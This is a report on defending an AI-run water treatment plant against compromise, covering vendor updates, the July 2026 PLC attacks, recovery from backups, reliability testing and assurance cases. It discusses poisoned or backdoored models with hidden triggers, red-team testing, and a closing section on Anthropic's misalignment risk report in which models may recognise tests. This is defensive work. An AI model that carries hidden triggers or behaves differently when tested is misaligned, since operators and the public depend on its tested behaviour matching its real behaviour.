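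Vendors' incident notices should also cover failures that no attacker caused. CISA wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If an AI used at 40 plants gives one of them a bad dose recommendation, the other plants need to hear about it that day.

### Secretive vendors and small buyers

Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so buyers of the most widely used models often can't get the details they most want. Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy: competitors could copy a carefully assembled dataset, and attackers could learn where to insert poisoned data. Operators also have confidential data to protect, and CISA advises them to specify whether a vendor may train on their plant data.

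A buyer doesn't always need the data itself. The vendor can record a dataset's hash now, so that it can't substitute another dataset undetected if an investigator asks for it later. It can also give a signed statement about its sources or let an independent reviewer examine them. In a memo, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers could begin by requiring vendors to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment-card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the outside components in their custom software. Friedman and Leiserson's approach is cheap for vendors, but they acknowledge that customers have to take the vendor's word that the internal records exist and are good enough.

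The waterworks is too small to dictate terms to a large AI company, which may offer it only a standard contract. Forty such plants buying the same product have a better chance of negotiating terms, and they can share costs. If specialists charged $100,000 to test the model, each plant would pay $2,500. Someone, such as a trade association or a regional authority, would need to organise the plants, and they would still be small customers to the company that made the language model.

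If the vendor still refuses, the operator can reduce the AI's authority to what the evidence supports. For example, a model the vendor won't explain could advise staff but not send commands. The smaller dosing pump and the float switch don't need the vendor's cooperation, which makes them especially valuable to a small operator. The waterworks should not accept less evidence for the same authority because the vendor refused.

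### One update at the waterworks

The vendor announces version 8 of its product. According to the notice, the vendor has retrained the dosing model on another winter's data and upgraded one library.

A machine separate from the AI server verifies the signature and hashes. Staff then compare the bills of materials for versions 7 and 8. Only the dosing model, its dataset and the library should differ, but the language model has changed too. The vendor says an engineer fine-tuned it again and forgot to mention the change. This is probably true, but a compromised vendor could also deliver a signed update with an unannounced change, so staff hold the update until they have a corrected notice and a record of the new training data.

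Next, staff run last year's 105,120 dosing decisions through both versions on an isolated computer and examine the largest differences. Most of these differences occur on cold days, as staff would expect after an extra winter of training. They also test cases the vendor hasn't seen, including frozen sensors, missing readings and a chlorine reading at a quarter of its true value.

CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, before moving to the live plant. The waterworks connects version 8 to a spare control server and PLC with a simulated tank. Testers send the control server doses outside the permitted range of 0.5 to 3 milligrams per litre and confirm that it refuses them.

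The live release has stages too:

- **Two weeks without control.** Version 8 receives live readings and calculates doses, but version 7 still runs the plant. This gives 4,032 decisions to compare.
- **One week with narrow control.** Version 8 may set doses between 0.8 and 1.2, during the day, with staff on site.
- **Full control** within the permitted range.

The vendor also staggers the release between customers, as CrowdStrike has done since its faulty file. The release goes to two plants first, then to eight, and then to the other 30. Every operator would prefer to be in the last group, so the vendor may have to offer the first two plants a discount or extra support.

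These stages are good at catching mistakes, but they could all miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare combination of readings triggers. If that behaviour commanded the maximum dose, the smaller pump would still keep the water at or below 3 milligrams per litre.

Before version 8 gets any control, staff also practise going back to version 7. They switch the PLC to its fixed dose so nobody has to hurry, unplug the vendor's connection and reinstall version 7 from the operator's own copy. The first attempt fails because the loading check blocks any version older than the newest one installed, to stop attackers from bringing back a version with known flaws. Staff change the check so that two named people can approve an older version by its hash.

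The second attempt also fails, because version 8 has converted the database of past readings to a format that version 7 can't read. From then on, staff copy the database before each update. The third attempt works and takes 25 minutes. It shows that the waterworks can return to version 7, although after a real compromise it would also have to confirm that version 7 was clean.

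## How is service kept up and restored after a failure?

In its practice run, the waterworks took 25 minutes to go back to version 7 of its AI. That is a poor guide to recovery from a real attack, because the operator then has to keep water flowing, repair the systems the attacker reached, and decide whether to trust the AI again. Customers notice within hours if the water stops. Repairs can take days as long as it keeps flowing, and the decision about the AI can wait weeks if the plant runs acceptably without it. An operator that treats these three tasks as one will probably reconnect the AI too early, because reconnecting it looks like the end of the emergency.

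### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

On Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July 2026, attackers tampered with equipment at more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in other states reported similar incidents. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached internet-exposed PLCs, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Staff could then no longer monitor the equipment connected to those PLCs, and in some cases could no longer control it. At least one organisation also found changes to its PLC programs. The damage depended on whether a PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

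Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, lost the use of its well and treatment plant. On Monday morning a plant worker noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running. At about 9:30 the city announced that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason" and asked residents to use less water, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Staff concluded that it was an attack after learning that at least four other communities had been hit. The mayor said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. The tower supplied the city while the plant was offline.

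The 90-minute figure is imprecise because the statement doesn't give a starting point. Staff discovered the problem early in the morning and the plant was still down at 9:30, so the outage may have lasted longer than the restoration. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports "a couple of hours" and attributes the recovery to manual control of the pump, not a backup. Both accounts could be true if staff ran the pump by hand while they restored the controls, but another operator would need to know which step brought the water back.

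Braham's water tower usually holds two days' water, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. The city still had to ask people to save water, perhaps because staff found the failure just when the tower was due to be refilled.

Braham restored service on the first day, but eight days later the city still didn't trust the plant's remote connection. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported on 4 August that the city was keeping the plant off the internet, so its two-person public works department had to be inside the building to change anything.

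In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, hackers compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. The city disconnected the PLCs from its cellular network and sent extra staff to check the sites in person. Water levels and quality stayed normal. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that Plymouth had its communications back by Tuesday afternoon.

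WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July in Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority serves more than 250,000 people. Some customers had little or no water until about 4 a.m. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure drops, so the authority told customers to boil their water. It lifted the advice on 28 July, after tests showed the water was safe. The authority says only that cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure.

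### Conflicting counts and an unnamed attacker

Published figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Minnesota's total of more than 30 includes every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not service was affected. Most of those systems remain unnamed because the state classifies the information as nonpublic, according to WNOV (2026). The FBI counted at least seven states whose utilities had reported incidents by 30 July. ABC News counted at least 12 by 4 August, though SecurityWeek's *Water Sector Cyberattacks Reportedly Hit at Least 12 States* names only a handful of them.

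CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems nationwide in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Greig's *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (2026) instead describes more than 100 entities as breached. Neither account shows how many lost service. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts Braham's outage on 13 July, two weeks before the city announced it, and that date is almost certainly a mistake.

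US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump said he didn't think it was an Iranian cyberattack, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). A Register article quoted in Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 26 August that federal agencies had still not attributed the campaign to any group.

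In September the State Department offered $10 million for information on the alleged head of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. The accusation Greig quotes is about attacks on infrastructure in general and doesn't mention the July campaign.

One suspect is a group called CyberAv3ngers. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found that this Iran-linked group had learned to rewrite PLC programs and fake the values that staff see. Those abilities matter more for recovery than the attacker's nationality, because a utility facing them can't assume that a PLC is sound once staff can log in again.

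### How far the July cases apply to AI

The attackers tampered with conventional controllers, and none of these accounts mentions AI in the affected plants. The cases still apply to the waterworks in one respect, because its AI also acts through PLCs. If an attacker locks the staff out of a PLC, the AI's set points may not reach the pump either. A tower and a hand switch help regardless of what stopped the automation.

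In other respects July was an easy test of recovery. The failures were obvious because pumps stopped and screens went blank. A model with hidden behaviour would go on setting sensible doses until something triggered that behaviour. An engineer can compare a PLC program with an approved copy, as FBI and EPA recommend, but nobody can read through a large language model that way. Staff at a plant where an AI has set every dose for years may also be out of practice at doing it themselves. The named cities provide evidence that small utilities can get through hours or days without their automation, but not about how long it takes to make an AI trustworthy again.

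### CISA's recovery advice and its cost

CISA had launched CI Fortify, the initiative behind the isolation steps described earlier, less than three months before these attacks. An official who leads its work on control systems explained that the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026). It asks operators to be able to provide essential services for weeks to months without vendors, and to repair compromised systems during that time. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes three parts to the recovery advice in Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026):

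- Document OT systems and back up critical files, so that staff don't have to recreate a network from scratch.
- Practise replacing compromised systems and changing over to manual operation.
- Find the recovery procedures that themselves need an outside connection, such as software that contacts a licensing server.

Software licences are easy to overlook. The waterworks could rebuild its control server in an hour from a perfect backup, but the software may then fail to start because it can't reach the vendor to check its licence. An offline licence, stored with the backup and tested once, would prevent this. A backup can also be useless if staff can't load it. After the July attacks, CISA (2026) advised operators to keep a known clean copy of each PLC's software in case an attacker changes the password, and pointed owners of one model to the manufacturer's instructions for regaining access.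 The waterworks could also keep a spare PLC, already programmed.

The advice isn't binding, and critics doubt that many operators can afford to follow it. daily.dev's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* cites experts who consider it mostly familiar continuity planning, and who say it is hard to follow because operators don't know all their dependencies and backup systems are expensive. Braham's mayor said that one more employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wants Congress to commit at least $3 billion in new multi-year grants, partly for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regular exercises.

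CISA offers to assess operators' plans, but its regional offices have lost many staff. In May, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency had approval to hire 329 people. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so even if all 329 did only these assessments, each would have to cover more than 450 systems.

These objections are mostly about who pays. Some of the measures, such as a printed wiring diagram and a tested hand switch, cost little, but staffing the switches around the clock is much more expensive.

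### How long the water and the staff last

The tower lasts 25 hours only if it is full when the pumps fail and demand stays normal, so staff should plan for less.

| Water in the tower | Demand | Supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m³, full | 80 m³/h, normal | 25 hours |
| 1,200 m³, where the float switch should start the pumps | 80 m³/h | 15 hours |
| 1,200 m³ | 60 m³/h, after an appeal to save water | 20 hours |
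| 1,200 m³ | 120 m³/h, during a large fire | 10 hours |

The tower also takes time to refill. If the pumps stop for 12 hours, it loses 960 cubic metres. If the plant can then raise its output to 120 cubic metres an hour, only 40 of those are left for refilling, which takes another 24 hours. The tower would therefore hold much less water in reserve if a second attack came the next morning.

Serving only the hospital and the fire station would make the supply last longer, but this requires valves in the right places. CISA's acting director said in May that an electricity company can choose which customers to supply, but water systems aren't designed for that. Storage also doesn't protect against bad water, because a tower full of over-chlorinated water prolongs the problem.

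Staff can run out before the water does. Suppose the waterworks also has 12 wells, booster pumps and valve stations around the town, which the control room normally watches. Without automation, a crew has to visit each one every two hours, and a visit takes half an hour including the drive. Each two-hour round then contains 12 × 0.5 = 6 hours of work, so the waterworks needs

6 ÷ 2 = 3 crews at all times

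Keeping three crews on duty around the clock for a week takes 504 crew-hours (3 × 168). At 40 hours per person, that requires 13 people working alone or 26 working in pairs, with no allowance for illness. A two-person department like Braham's could supply 80 hours.

An operator can reduce this number before an emergency. If only four of the sites can overflow or run dry within a few hours, and the other eight are safe for eight hours at a time, the requirement falls to

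(4 × 0.5) ÷ 2 + (8 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 1.5 crews

or 252 crew-hours a week. Seven people could do that working alone. A float switch at one of the four urgent sites might cost less than a few weeks of extra visits.

Restoring ordinary automation before the AI saves the most staff time. Once the PLCs run verified programs with a fixed dose and simple level switches, crews can go back to occasional inspections. A manager whose staff are in their third week of night shifts will be tempted to reconnect the AI whether or not it is safe. That temptation is much weaker if the plant already runs automatically, even at a slightly higher cost.

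### Securing the evidence and the accounts

Suppose that on 3 December the separate chlorine alarm sounds and staff find that the AI has been commanding excessive doses. They set the PLC to its fixed dose and unplug the cable between the AI server and the control server. This brings the dosing under control, so staff need not rush to do anything else to the AI.

Staff should disconnect the AI server from every network but leave it switched on. Its memory may contain an intruder's program or the exact text a language model was acting on, and either would be lost when the power goes off. Staff then copy the memory and disks and record a cryptographic hash of each copy. They also save the model file, its settings, the database of readings and the control server's own record of commands. Restoring a backup onto the same machine is faster but overwrites evidence that could date the break-in. With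 a spare server, staff can preserve the old machine and start restoring service on the spare the same day.

Staff disable the AI's account on the control server because stolen credentials would still work after the AI server is unplugged. They also disable every other password or key stored on the AI server, and the vendor's remote access. The replacement AI gets a new account with new credentials.

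### Why the newest backup may be poisoned

Staff normally want to restore the newest backup because it loses the least work. After an attack, that backup is also the most likely to contain whatever the attacker installed. Under the waterworks' threat description, an attacker can prepare unnoticed for 30 days, so if the operator keeps nightly backups for only two weeks, all of them could be compromised.

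The model, its data and the server it runs on may also have been compromised on different days. Suppose the evidence shows that the intruder entered the AI server on 3 November and began falsifying chlorine readings on 10 November. On 20 November the vendor retrained the dosing model on data that included the false readings, and on 24 November the waterworks installed the retrained model as version 9.

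| Item | Newest copy | What staff can use |
|---|---|---|
| AI server software | Backup of 2 December | Original installation files; every backup since 3 November is suspect |
| Chlorine readings | 3 December | Readings up to 9 November, plus later ones that match the separate outlet sensor |
| Dosing model | Version 9 | Version 8, if its training ended before 3 November |
| PLC programs | Backup of 2 December | A copy that matches the program the engineers approved |
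| Passwords and keys | In use until 3 December | None; staff replace them all |

Restoring the 2 December backup would bring back the intruder's programs, the false readings and the poisoned model. The backup would still install without trouble, and the restored system would run normally on most days.

The FBI and EPA warn operators to check backups of PLC programs for malicious logic before restoring them. Engineers can inspect those programs, but even specialised scanners miss some poisoned AI models, so a backup's date is often better evidence that a model is clean than an inspection is. A fingerprint of the model helps only if the operator recorded it before the break-in and kept it where the intruder couldn't change it.

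How many past versions an operator needs to keep depends on how often the model changes. A contract that guarantees the last three versions covers about three months if the vendor retrains monthly, but only three days if it retrains daily. The malicious code in SolarWinds' product went undiscovered for about nine months, so the waterworks might make an offline copy of the model and its data each month and keep it for two years.

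If nobody can establish when an attacker got in, the operator may have to retrain the model using only readings it can check against laboratory samples or another independent record. The plant stays on the fixed dose until the retraining is done.

### Rebuilding the AI and returning its authority

Staff build the new AI server from clean installation files and install version 8, or ask the vendor to retrain the dosing model without the suspect readings. Leaving out everything from 10 November to 3 December removes 24 days, under 7% of a year's data. Staff also close the route the intruder used, because a backup restores old weaknesses along with old settings. A PLC restored with its default password and internet connection could fall to the same attack the next day.

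Staff can use the saved evidence to test the rebuilt system. On an isolated computer, they give version 8 the inputs that version 9 received before its harmful commands. If version 8 outputs safe doses, the fault probably came with the new version. If it outputs the same excessive doses, the model may be sound and the sensor readings false, in which case replacing the model would not fix the problem.

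Next, the AI runs alongside the fallback without controlling the plant. The PLC keeps dosing at its fixed rate while the AI records what it would have done, and staff compare both with laboratory tests of how much chlorine the water needs. In an ordinary update, the old version of the AI runs the plant and serves as the comparison, but after a compromise the old version may be unreliable too. Staff should write down what counts as a failure before they start, or they may explain away each strange proposal.

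The AI can then regain its authority in stages:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Before it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record proposed doses that nobody uses | Two weeks, or 4,032 proposals, with every large deviation explained |
| 2 | Advise; staff test the water and enter the dose | Two weeks, including work by every shift |
| 3 | Set doses between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/l by day, with staff on site | A month that includes a storm or other sudden change in the water |
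| 4 | Set doses between 0.5 and 3 mg/l at any hour | A month without an unexplained command |
| 5 | Schedule the pumps as well | The float switch passes another test |

Any unexplained command sends the AI back to stage 1. The times are invented, and a plant with faster or more dangerous processes might need longer. The smaller dosing pump and the float switch stay permanently, because no trial period can rule out a hidden trigger.

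Someone other than the vendor should decide each change in the AI's authority, because the vendor wants its product back in use. Maple Plain, another Minnesota city hit in July, offers a simple model for recording these decisions. Its mayor ended the local emergency on 29 July by signing a numbered proclamation, after consulting city staff, utility operators and the responding agencies (City of Maple Plain, 2026). The waterworks could record each change the same way, with a date, a name and the evidence behind it.

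### What a recovery drill must record

A written recovery plan shows only that a plan exists. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary attack, which can show that they know the plan but not that the spare PLC starts. CISA recommends practice, and the FBI and EPA want operators to routinely test backups, standby systems and manual operation. For such a test to count as evidence, the record should show someone who wasn't there what staff restored, how quickly, and under what conditions.

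| Record | Example from a drill at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Saturday, 02:00; tower at 1,300 m³; AI, control server and vendor connection unavailable |
| People | Three on-call staff; the engineer who wrote the plan took no part |
| Service | Pumps running by hand at 03:10; lowest tower level 1,207 m³; chlorine 0.9 to 1.1 mg/l by hand test |
| System | Control server rebuilt at 06:40 |
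| AI | Still without authority when the drill ended |
| Backup used | Its date and fingerprint, who checked it, and against what |
| Help | One phone call to the vendor, which would not be possible in isolation |
| Failures | A licence check needed the internet; one hand switch had rusted |

The record gives separate recovery times for the water and the control server because a single figure would hide the difference, as it does in the accounts of Braham. It includes the phone call because a drill that relied on the vendor doesn't show that the waterworks could manage alone. Staff should also record failures they fixed on the spot, since the person who knew how to free the rusted switch may be away next time.

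To produce evidence about an attack, testers have to interfere with the recovery itself. They could plant a harmless but unauthorised change in the newest backup and see whether staff find it before restoring the backup. Staff who restore the altered backup fail the drill, however quickly they do it. Testers could also make the electronic copy of the plan unavailable, or disable the first fallback that staff try.

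No operator can rehearse several months of isolation, but the waterworks could run by hand for 24 hours and count the hours people worked. The drill would include a shift change and a night without the control room. Three crews should need 72 crew-hours. If they need 90 because visits last longer in the dark, a week of manual operation would take 630 crew-hours instead of 504, and the operator would need 16 people instead of 13.

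## How much testing shows that a safeguard works under attack?

The waterworks' 24-hour drill is a single trial. If staff keep the water safe, the drill shows that they can, but they might still fail one time in five. An operator needs many trials to estimate how often a safeguard fails, and the estimate applies only to the conditions tested.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of the occasions when the plant needs it. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run would be unlikely if p were large, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

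(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. At one drill a quarter, the waterworks would need 75 years to run that many. Three years of drills without a failure, 12 in total, support only the claim that it fails less than 22% of the time.

If a safeguard fails once, the same claim requires 473 trials instead of 300. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate in the claim, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If the operator then repairs it, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version. A vendor that retrains its model every month may never collect enough trials of any one version.

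The trials also have to be independent. If testers send the same command for a forbidden dose to the same PLC 300 times in an afternoon, they learn little more than they would from one trial.

### Integrity levels and very high reliability

Engineers use the international standard IEC 61508 to grade safety equipment by safety integrity level. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, each level limits how often the equipment may fail when needed.

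| Integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed | Time at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 years |

Engineers show that equipment meets level 3 by using failure records from thousands of similar valves and relays to calculate how often a combination of them will fail, rather than by testing one plant for 750 years. The standard deals with design mistakes separately, through rules on how engineers develop and check the equipment. Failure records are a sensible way to predict wear, but none of them cover someone trying to defeat the equipment. In the 2017 Triton case, attackers rewrote the software on Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which the company sells for use up to level 3.

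Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, a target used for aircraft. By the rule above, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. Writing several versions of the software and taking a majority vote of their outputs doesn't help, because showing that the versions fail independently would take equally long tests.

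Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep working. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, then after t years without a failure, the chance of surviving another s years is t ÷ (t + s). An AI that has run the waterworks for one year without a dangerous command has a 50% chance of going another year without one and a 9% chance of going another ten. The operator can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

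### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

All these figures assume that future demands on the safeguard will resemble the trials. An attacker looks for the demand that the trials missed.

Suppose the control server sends the dose to the PLC as one of 65,536 possible numbers, and a programming error in the safeguard lets one forbidden number through. Three hundred random trials have less than a 0.5% chance of including that number, so the safeguard will almost certainly pass the test. But an attacker who can read the program can find the number without guessing.

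In this case testers can try all 65,536 numbers in under two hours at ten a second, so they don't have to sample. But if the error appears only after a particular pair of commands, trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs at the same rate would take almost 14 years.

Even an attacker who can only try at random may get many attempts. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 46 attempts has a 37% chance of at least one success. At the pace in AISI's network test, one AI agent could make as many as 46 attempts in 30 days.

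Defences that stop every attack in a fixed set often fail once attackers can study them and adapt.

Testers therefore need the same freedom. In an adaptive test, they get the plant's documents, see the result of each attempt and have time to change their method. If staff fix a weakness, the testers learn what the fix was and try again. They then report how much effort they made and what it achieved. For the waterworks, they might write, "Two specialists with the best AI tools of December 2026 controlled the AI server for 20 working days and did not get the water above 4 milligrams per litre." Nobody can turn that into a failure rate, but an operator can compare it with the effort a real attacker might make.

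The testers may also have failed because they weren't skilled enough. The operator can check this by hiding ten harmless weaknesses in the test system beforehand. If the testers find eight, their true success rate on weaknesses of that kind is probably between 44% and 97%. If they find only two, their failure to break the dose limit is weak evidence that the limit works. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a good score is only a rough measure of the testers' ability to find real ones.

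A statement of effort also goes out of date as attackers' tools improve. After an improvement like the one AISI measured, the waterworks should repeat its test even if nothing at the plant has changed.

### Do proof and simple hardware avoid the problem?

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. An engineer could prove that the PLC program never passes on a dose above 3 milligrams per litre. That would rule out the single forbidden number and the forbidden pair, which no amount of random testing could do.

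But the proof holds only while the PLC runs the program that the engineer analysed and any sensor it relies on is accurate. An attacker will target assumptions like these because the proof rules out other attacks. The proof is still useful because staff can check a short list of assumptions more easily than billions of command sequences. Proof is much less useful for a language-model assistant because nobody can write an exact specification of safe advice.

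Simple hardware, such as the smaller dosing pump or the flow switch, has no program for an attacker to rewrite. It does wear out, but ordinary statistics can handle wear because those failures aren't timed to do the most harm. Suppose flow switches of this model stick once in ten years on average and staff test the waterworks' switch once a year. A stuck switch goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut that to 0.4%, which moves the switch from the failure rates of level 1 to those of level 2.

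An attacker could wait for the switch to stick, or attack while maintenance staff have it disconnected. Hardware therefore mostly protects against remote commands, but it remains vulnerable through everything around it, including its wiring, its upkeep and the chemicals that pass through it.

### What each kind of test can show

No single method covers software, equipment and people. The numbers of trials below are estimates for the waterworks.

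| Method | Possible number of trials | What a pass can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A million overnight | The safety logic holds for many flows, doses and delays | Anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop: a real PLC with a simulated tank | About 300 a month | The real program and its timing cope with hostile commands | Wiring, pumps and people |
| Red team on a copy of the plant's systems | One campaign of several weeks | Skilled testers searched for the worst case and didn't find one | Differences between the copy and the plant |
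| Threat-led test on live systems | One every few years | A realistic attack fails against the real network and staff | The last, dangerous steps, which testers can't take |
| Surprise drill | Four a year | Staff notice and respond at an inconvenient hour | Attacks that nobody thought to rehearse |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can cut the 75 years of testing to 31 days, but only for the PLC's part of the safeguard. Each of the 300 trials takes about two and a half hours, because the PLC runs at its normal speed and the trial must last long enough for the simulated tank to pass its limit. These trials do not replace 300 drills with staff.

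Simulation is good at finding candidates for an attack and poor at ruling attacks out, as Blakely's comparison with a real facility showed.

The most realistic method comes from European finance, where regulators require some firms to use it. Specialists study which attackers are likely to target a bank, then imitate them against the bank's live systems for about three months, while only a handful of its staff know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders go through the attack together. A test like this can reveal a forgotten account or an alarm that nobody answers, neither of which would exist in a clean copy of the systems.

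A waterworks can't reverse a test dose that customers have drunk, the way a bank can reverse a test payment. Old PLCs can also crash when a tester scans them. The waterworks could let testers attack the live office network, stop them at the control server, and have them continue on a copy of the control system. For the last step, staff could divert the dosing pump's outlet into a container and dose the water by hand for an hour, so that the testers could send commands to the real pump without adding chlorine to the water.

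The order matters because each method costs more per trial than the one before. Simulation can find the worst combinations of flow and delay, and the spare PLC can confirm which ones cause problems on real hardware. A red team that starts from those results doesn't spend weeks looking for problems that simulation could have found overnight.

### Research conditions and working plants

Suppliers often support their products with research results instead of tests at a plant. In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues compared the conditions AI-security researchers usually assume with those in working infrastructure. Researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline, using a system with clear boundaries, suitable data and an attacker with limited abilities. Operators have to keep the service running, can see only part of what their systems do, and depend on old equipment and closed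 vendor products.

The review traces five gaps to this difference. Researchers measure what AI can do in a controlled setting, while defenders have to wait for people to validate an alarm and approve a response. Researchers can often inspect a model and its data, but an operator's contract may forbid close inspection. Test systems rarely include connections to other organisations. Researchers often include human oversight in their designs without checking whether staff could use it in time, and they assume expertise that many operators don't have.

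These gaps can make a good safeguard unusable. For example, a plant that can stop for only a few hours a year may be unable to use a defence that needs frequent retraining. Guidelines may call for "monitoring" or "human oversight" without specifying who can quarantine a model, what staff should record or when they should switch to the fallback.

Thapa and colleagues also criticise the usual tests of adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate manipulation). Researchers often alter the input to one model and measure the effect, but a real attacker may combine poisoned data, hostile text, a misused account and interference with the physical process. The review calls for evidence of "compositional robustness", which means staying safe when several of these happen together. It also recommends realistic test environments for measuring how often attacks succeed, how long containment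 takes, whether staff can act on the alarms and whether the fallback starts safely.

The review's diagnosis is convincing, but the team based it on their own sorting of the literature and ran no trials. An operator can use the review to decide which differences to ask a supplier about, but not to calculate how much worse a product will perform at the operator's own plant.

For the waterworks, the supplier should test with the product as sold, a PLC as old as the one at the plant, and the usual on-call staff. If the test needs help from the vendor's best engineer, the result doesn't show that the safeguard would work at a plant without that help.

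### An assurance case for the dose cap

An operator ends up with very different kinds of evidence, such as proofs, measurements, drills and red-team reports. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety or security to the evidence for it. For the waterworks' smaller dosing pump, the claim could be:

*An attacker who fits the December 2026 threat description cannot use the dosing pump to raise the water leaving the tank above 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, even after reprogramming every PLC.*

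The argument begins with physics. Water in the tank starts below the limit, and dosing can't make it more concentrated than the water coming in. The pump adds at most 240 grams an hour, and the flow switch cuts its power if the flow falls below 70 cubic metres an hour. The highest possible concentration of the incoming water is therefore 240 ÷ 70 = 3.4 milligrams per litre. This depends on three things:

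| What must be true | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The pump adds at most 240 grams an hour | Staff run it at full speed into a measuring vessel every quarter | A reading above 240 |
| The pump has no power when the flow is below 70 | Staff lower the flow every month and watch the pump stop | A switch that sticks, or a wire that bypasses it |
| No network message can change either of these | A wiring inspection, and 20 days of attempts by testers who control every PLC | A connection missing from the drawings |

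The same physics applies to every possible command, so the operator only needs to check a few facts about the equipment, and keep checking them. This doesn't require 300 attacks on the whole plant.

The strongest counterargument is that the pump limits the volume of chlorine solution, not the grams of chlorine. It moves up to two litres an hour, which contain 240 grams only if the solution has 120 grams per litre. If a delivery has 150 grams per litre, because the supplier made a mistake or someone broke into the office system and altered the order, the pump can add 300 grams an hour. At the normal flow, this brings the incoming water to 3.75 milligrams per litre, which is still safe. But if an attacker also slows the flow to 70 cubic metres an hour, the water reaches 4.3 milligrams per litre, which breaks the claim even though the system would pass a test of either change alone.

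The waterworks can repair the case by measuring the strength of every delivery and refusing anything above 130 grams per litre. The worst result is then 260 ÷ 70 = 3.7. This rule adds a fourth row to the table, with the delivery records as evidence. The operator should also note as an exception that the claim doesn't hold while the larger, hand-switched pump is running after a storm. Someone therefore has to stand beside that pump and confirm afterwards that it is off.

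Assurance cases have a poor record when the people who write them only want to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, completed a year earlier, had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An operator can reduce this risk by paying someone to look for flaws in the argument as well as to attack the plant. A person with no hacking skill could find the solution-strength problem by trying to disprove the claim.

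### What an independent reviewer adds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure for a far less settled question, whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims and lists ways in which they could be wrong. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. In four supporting claims, Anthropic rates this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but they support it much less if they share a flaw. Anthropic names one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

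Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

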